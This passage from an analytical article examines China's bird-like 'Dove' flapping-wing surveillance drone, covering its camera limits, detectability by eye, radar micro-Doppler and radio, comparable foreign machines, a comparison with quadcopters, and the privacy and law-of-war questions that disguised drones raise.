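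With a narrower lens that had a 10° field of view, each pixel would cover 4 millimetres at 30 metres, and a head would span about 37 pixels. But the picture would cover an area only 5 metres wide and 3 metres deep, so at the Dove's cruising speed of 10 metres per second, a person standing still would be in view for about 0.3 seconds. The Dove's body also rocks with every wingbeat, and a tilt of one degree would shift the view by a tenth of its width. Tilting the camera forwards would bring faces into view but put them further away. The published version of the Dove is suited to watching places and movements, but would be poor at identifying strangers.

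### What could a 20-minute drone add?

The IJOP is powerful because it ties each record to an identity number, which the Dove's video can't provide by itself. Police could still use the drone to follow someone they had already identified, as long as the battery lasted and the person stayed within radio range.

The Dove also can't watch a place continuously, as a fixed camera can. Covering one spot for 24 hours would take 72 flights of 20 minutes each, not counting travel time. In calm air, a single flight at 100 metres could cover a strip 12 kilometres long and 115 metres wide, or about 1.4 square kilometres. In a city full of fixed cameras, this adds little except a view into courtyards and other places the cameras can't see.

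Officials did want such gaps closed. In a 2017 directive quoted by Human Rights Watch, Xinjiang's Communist Party secretary demanded round-the-clock, "three-dimensional" surveillance with "no blind spots". But an ordinary quadcopter can hover over a courtyard and hold its camera much steadier than the Dove can. The Dove's advantage is that people may not notice it, which matters less where the authorities put checkpoints and cameras in plain sight. It would matter most for discreetly watching a particular house or gathering, and that use would also be the least likely to leave a public record.

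Border patrol, one of the uses Song named, suits the aircraft better. In areas without fixed cameras, a foot patrol could launch it by hand to look for people or vehicles beyond the next ridge. The picture from 100 metres would be good enough, because the patrol would not need to recognise faces. The main obstacle would be strong mountain wind, which could keep the drone from getting back.

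## How hard are bird-like drones to detect, and who else has them?

From a hundred metres away, most people would probably mistake the Dove for a bird, and a radar that identifies drones by their spinning rotors might also misclassify it. Its live video link is easier to detect. Nobody appears to have published a test of the Dove against human observers or an air-defence radar, so the evidence consists of the developers' anecdotes, geometric estimates and measurements of other machines.

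### By eye and by ear

The developers' evidence is mostly about how animals react. Xuan and colleagues report that real birds often flew alongside the Dove in tests. An unnamed member of the project told Chen that the drone reproduced about 90% of a real dove's movements and that the sheep in the Inner Mongolia test ignored it. A bird of prey also attacked Homing Pigeon in 2023.

None of this shows that the drone would fool a person. Birds approach aircraft for several reasons, including to drive them away, and raptors attack quadcopters too. The sheep story doesn't include the drone's height, and nobody seems to have flown a quadcopter over the same flock for comparison. Chen doesn't explain how the 90% figure was measured.

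The university has since tried to calculate how close an imitation can come before it gives itself away. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Development of Minimal Biorobotic Stealth Distance and Its Application*, assume that the eye can separate two points 2.34 arcminutes apart (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). At 100 metres that is about 7 centimetres. In simplified form, their stealth distance is

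$$D = \frac{\Delta S + \Delta M}{6.82 \times 10^{-4}}$$

where $\Delta S$ is the aircraft's excess size over the animal it imitates. $\Delta M$ is how far its wingtips stray from the animal's wingbeat, after an allowance for differences between real animals. The team's own dragonfly-like aircraft scored 112.9 metres, nearly all of it because of its size. A larger robot dragonfly from the German company Festo scored 418 metres, and a living dragonfly that carried steering equipment scored zero.

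The Dove should do well on this measure. Its 60-centimetre wingspan is no larger than a pigeon's, so only its wingbeat could distinguish it from one. But the dragonfly's 113-metre figure assumes poorer eyesight than normal, which favours the drone. Opticians define normal vision as the ability to resolve one arcminute, and at that resolution the distance would be about 265 metres. Even on the paper's assumption, eightfold binoculars would increase it to 900 metres.

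Zhang and colleagues also model a mission in which the aircraft circles at its stealth distance, dashes in, hovers near the target and retreats. Song's group was therefore designing for covert reconnaissance by 2024, although the dragonfly's battery could not yet keep it hovering.

There is less evidence on noise. Xuan and colleagues report that the Dove's noise level is below 60 decibels at 10 metres. Sound from a small source fades by about 20 decibels with each tenfold increase in distance, so the drone should be below 40 decibels at 100 metres. Traffic would drown that out, but someone in a quiet valley might hear it.

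The figure also doesn't show that the Dove is quieter than a rotor drone. The European Union's 2019 drone regulation capped the sound power of one class of drones, those under 900 grams, at 85 decibels, or about 54 decibels at 10 metres in open air. In *隐蔽性极强!未来战场看“鸟群”出击* (2025), a segment on the news site Huanqiu, an exhibitor at a Beijing trade fair told Chinese state television that flapping aircraft make less noise than rotor or fixed-wing ones, but gave no measurements. The Dove would be quietest when gliding with its motor stopped.

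### How a radar sees a wingbeat

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. An approaching object raises the frequency of the echo and a receding one lowers it, which is called the Doppler effect. Parts that move relative to an object's body add their own frequency shifts, and the resulting pattern is called a micro-Doppler signature. *Introduction to Drone Detection Radar with Emphasis on Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) gives helicopter blades and birds' wings as typical causes.

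A part that moves towards the radar at speed $v$ shifts an echo of wavelength $\lambda$ by

$$f_D = \frac{2v}{\lambda}$$

For a wing of length $r$ that beats smoothly $f$ times a second through a total angle $\Phi$ (in radians), the tip's top speed is

$$v_{\max} = \pi f \Phi r$$

The Dove's wings are each about 30 centimetres long and beat 10 times a second. The team's specifications don't give the angle they swing through, but assuming it is 60°, the tips reach nearly 10 metres per second (m/s). For a 10 GHz radar, this motion shifts the echo's frequency by about 660 Hz. The tip of a small drone's rotor, moving at 100 m/s, shifts it by about 6,700 Hz.

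That tenfold gap in tip speed distinguishes a Dove from a quadcopter, but not from a pigeon. A bird with wings as long as the Dove's, beating six times a second through 100°, would have the same top tip speed. To tell the two apart, a radar would have to measure the rhythm of the wingbeats. The Dove's beat is faster than that bird's and probably more regular.

The viewing angle also makes the Dove harder to detect. The figures above assume that the tip moves straight towards the radar, but wings move mainly up and down. If the drone is 100 metres up and a kilometre away, only a tenth of the wings' vertical speed is towards a radar on the ground, and the shift falls to about 65 Hz. A quadcopter's blades turn in a roughly horizontal circle, so the same radar measures nearly their full speed.

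### Could it fool a military radar?

In the 2018 report, Li Yachao, a military radar researcher in Xi'an, said the Dove's wing movement was lifelike enough to fool even the most sensitive radar systems. Real feathers on the body might distort the echo further. Li also said there was "no guarantee" that newer designs such as holographic radar would detect such a drone, especially among real birds. Chen reports no measurements to support Li's opinion.

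A radar may miss a bird-like drone altogether or, more likely, detect it and label it a bird. Being mislabelled may be just as useful to the drone's operator, because air-defence systems often filter out birds to keep the display clear.

Most of the measurements concern the easier task of telling rotors from wings. *Radar micro-Doppler signatures of drones and birds at K-band and W-band* (Rahman and Robertson, 2018) reports distinctive signatures for three models of drone and four species of bird, recorded at 24 and 94 GHz. *SP-WVD with Adaptive-Filter-Bank-Supported RF Sensor for Low RCS Targets’ Nonlinear Micro-Doppler Signature/Pattern* describes an experiment in which a robot bird flapped two or three times a second 45 metres from the sensor while a three-bladed propeller turned 50 metres away. The wings produced a band of frequencies up to about 17 Hz, while the propeller produced a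 single tone at 93 Hz, matching the rate at which its blades came round.

Kang, Forstén and colleagues (2024), in *Millimeter Wave Radar Measurements*, trained neural networks to distinguish small drones from birds at 60 GHz, and the method worked even with a lot of noise. But they used a flapping robot in place of a real bird. If the robot is a good enough substitute, software trained this way would probably classify the Dove as a bird, which partly supports Li.

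Telling a robot bird from a live one is harder. In *Multimodal-Fusion and Recognition of Flapping-Wing Targets Using Laser Micro-Doppler*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with a laser, which picks up the same kind of Doppler shifts as radar, and compared three standard classification methods.

| Method | Wing motion only | With polarisation and infrared added |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 66.66% | 99.83% |
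| Support vector machine | 66.67% | 99.67% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 33.33% | 95.33% |

Wing motion alone was a poor guide, as Li would have predicted. The researchers could tell the drones from birds when they added the target's heat pattern and the way each surface changed the polarisation of light. Real feathers might make the polarisation more bird-like, but they would not give a motor and battery the heat pattern of a living body. These scores are for noise-free conditions, so a sensor in the field would probably do worse.

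Chinese researchers, some of them in the military, are also working on how to tell drones from birds. In their review *Radar low altitude target detection and prevention*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) rate micro-Doppler as a fairly robust way to do this, but find that no single feature is dependable in complex surroundings. The lead author works at the PLA's Naval Aviation University. The review cites one study in which a network used micro-Doppler to recognise small targets, including robot birds. Flight paths offer another clue, because drones tend to fly more steadily than birds. A Dove flying straight between programmed points might be identifiable this way.

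The holographic radar that Li mentioned has also improved. It covers the whole area with one wide beam and forms many narrow receiving beams at once, so it observes every target continuously and can build up weak echoes over time. In *Low-altitude Target Dataset and Multifeature Recognition Method Based on Holographic Staring Radar*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one to record quadcopters, small birds, flocks, large migratory birds and ground objects at distances of 0.3 to 10 kilometres. The best standard model they tested on the radar's Doppler images correctly labelled 89.8% of all samples and 96.8% of those from small birds.

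A radar that can follow small birds would probably detect the Dove. But Tian and colleagues' nine categories didn't include flapping drones, so their software would have mislabelled a Dove, most likely as a bird. They also warn that micro-Doppler signatures fade at long range and when birds glide. Li's claim is therefore plausible if it means that the Dove could hide among birds, but the measurements don't support a claim that it is invisible to radar.

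### The radio link

Unlike a real pigeon, the Dove transmits video, and anybody nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal from its 2.4 GHz link. *Micro-UAV Detection and Classification from RF Fingerprints Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2019) describes how such signals can be used to detect small drones and identify their type. Two or more direction-finding receivers can also locate a transmitter.

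In a city, the signal would be one of many, because Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use the same band, but it would stand out in open country or along a border. To avoid this, the Dove could fly a stored route with its transmitter off and record the video, but the operator couldn't watch it until the drone returned.

### Earlier and foreign machines

The CIA was developing drones that looked like animals decades before the Dove. TWZ's *Chinese Sea Dragon Commandos Show Off Drones That Look Just Like Birds* describes the agency's work on Project Aquiline at Area 51 in the late 1960s. Aquiline looked like a large bird but used a propeller, and it never became operational. In the 1970s the agency built the Insectothopter, a dragonfly-sized machine with flapping wings that was meant to carry a listening device. According to the CIA's museum, it proved too hard to control in a crosswind.

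AeroVironment built the Nano Hummingbird for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and showed it in 2011. Unlike the Dove, it could hover. Other bird-like machines had civilian purposes. Festo built SmartBird, a robotic herring gull, as a demonstration, and the Dutch firm Clear Flight Solutions built Robird to scare birds away from airports and crops.

| Flapping aircraft | Builder | Weight | Endurance |
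|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Hummingbird | AeroVironment, United States | 19 g | 8 min |
| SmartBird | Festo, Germany | 450 g | 8 min |
| Robird | Clear Flight Solutions, Netherlands | – | under 10 min |
| Eagle | Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, China | 1,500 g | 20 min |
| Dove | NPU, China | 245 g | 20 min |

The Robird figure comes from Chen. The other figures come from Xuan and colleagues, who had an interest in a comparison that favored the Dove. The Dove matched the endurance of an aircraft six times its weight.

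There is less evidence of secret use. According to TWZ, examples recovered in Iraq and Pakistan during the US "war on terror" strongly suggest that somebody used bird-like drones there, at least on a limited scale. TWZ gives this only one sentence and doesn't say who made the drones or whether their wings moved. They may have had fixed wings. Chen reports that in 2013 the US Army bought more than 30 fixed-wing drones that looked like birds of prey.

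Hobbyists can now buy something similar. *Remote-control eagle flies by flapping its wings and soaring* (Coxworth, 2026) describes the Eagle X, which was on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in early December 2026 at an advertised price of $799. It has a 1.6-metre wingspan and a camera module, flies for 15 minutes, and can loop and glide.

### Chinese displays since 2024

Videos that spread online in August 2024 showed the Jiaolong ("Sea Dragon") Commandos, a special operations unit of the PLA's marines, with two kinds of bird-like drone. One was between a sparrow and a pigeon in size, and a commando launched it while standing in water in what looked like a city park. The other was closer in size to a raven or a hawk. TWZ suggests such drones could carry cameras or very small warheads, but notes that it is unknown how actively the unit fields them.

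None of these accounts links the commandos' drones to NPU. TWZ mentions the university's endurance records in the same article, but only as an example of Chinese work on such aircraft. The smaller drone also looks too small to be the Dove, and the larger one too big. The unit could have bought the drones from a commercial supplier.

A year later, bird-like drones appeared at the 2025 World Robot Conference in Beijing. State television described one that flies by itself, recognises targets and sends pictures. According to Chinascope's *China Debuts Bionic Robotic Bird with Battlefield Potential*, it can also relay information to allied units. The models ranged from eagles to sparrows, so that operators could choose one to match the local birds. State television called them hard to identify with the naked eye, but this was a reporter's impression at a trade fair. Like the evidence from the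 sheep, it did not come from a controlled test.

### Why not use a quadcopter?

A small rotor drone is better than the Dove at almost everything except looking like a bird. The DJI Mini 3 Pro, one of the quadcopters that Tian and colleagues measured, weighs almost the same as the Dove. The table compares the Dove's 2020 figures with those DJI published for the Mini 3 Pro in 2022.

| | Dove | DJI Mini 3 Pro |
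|---|---|---|
| Weight | 245 g | 249 g |
| Flight time | 20 min | 34 min |
| Strongest wind | 7.9 m/s | 10.7 m/s |
| Video | 720p | 4K |
| Can hover | No | Yes |
| Can glide | Yes | No |

Rotor drones can hover, which matters most for surveillance. They can also carry heavier loads as they get bigger, but a larger flapping drone would have to pass for a larger and rarer bird. The exhibitor in Beijing acknowledged that stability, control and efficiency were still difficult for flapping aircraft.

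The best technical argument for flapping drones is that they can glide, which saves power and reduces noise. If one could match Homing Pigeon's reported three-hour flight while carrying a working camera, it would fly much longer than the quadcopter.

Otherwise, the case for a bird-like drone rests on concealment, which depends on the setting. A pigeon-shaped drone is inconspicuous over a town square at noon. The disguise helps less at night, when pigeons rarely fly and a dark quadcopter high up is also hard to see. Most police and survey work doesn't require a disguise, which may be why Yang described the scale of use as small.

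### Privacy and disguised cameras

The privacy objection is that a disguise takes away people's chance to respond. Someone who notices a quadcopter over the garden can go indoors, complain or look for the pilot, but won't do so if they mistake the drone for a pigeon. Once people know that such drones exist, any bird might be a camera, so even people whom nobody is watching can feel watched.

Article 26 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires conspicuous signs where anyone installs cameras in public places, and limits such cameras to what public security needs. A drone that passes for a bird defeats the purpose of a sign, although a court might decide that "installing" covers only fixed equipment. The government would probably cite Article 35, which lets state bodies withhold notice when giving it would impede their duties.

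In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that some surveillance has to be secret, but held that states may use it only where it is strictly necessary and the law provides adequate safeguards against abuse. By that reasoning, independent authorisation and later review of a drone's flights matter more than its disguise. The ruling doesn't bind China, and the agencies that reportedly fly the Dove have published no rules for such authorisation or review.

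Another reply is that people can't expect privacy for things anyone could see from the air. The US Supreme Court took this view in *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), when it ruled that police didn't need a warrant to look into a fenced garden from an aeroplane at 1,000 feet. The argument is weaker for the Dove because it would have to fly far lower to see much, at heights where people don't expect aircraft.

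### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war applies only in armed conflict, so it doesn't cover peacetime police use in Xinjiang or elsewhere. For a unit like the Jiaolong Commandos, the main rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which China has joined. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that they are entitled to protection under the law of war, or must give it, with the intention of betraying that trust. Pretending to surrender is the standard example. The article expressly permits ruses, such as camouflage and decoys.

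A bird disguise is almost certainly a lawful ruse. Soldiers have no duty under Article 37 to spare a bird, so a drone that looks like one doesn't abuse any legal protection. All camouflage exploits an enemy's assumptions, so exploiting people's trust in something harmless doesn't make the disguise perfidy. Soldiers who learn of it may start shooting at real birds, but harm to wildlife is a separate matter.

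Adding explosives makes the question harder. A 1996 protocol on mines and booby-traps, which China has also joined, bans booby-traps attached to or associated with animals or their carcasses. It also bans booby-traps that look like harmless portable objects and are specially built to hold explosives. A drone that an operator steers into a target doesn't fit these descriptions well, but one left on the ground to explode when someone picks it up probably does.
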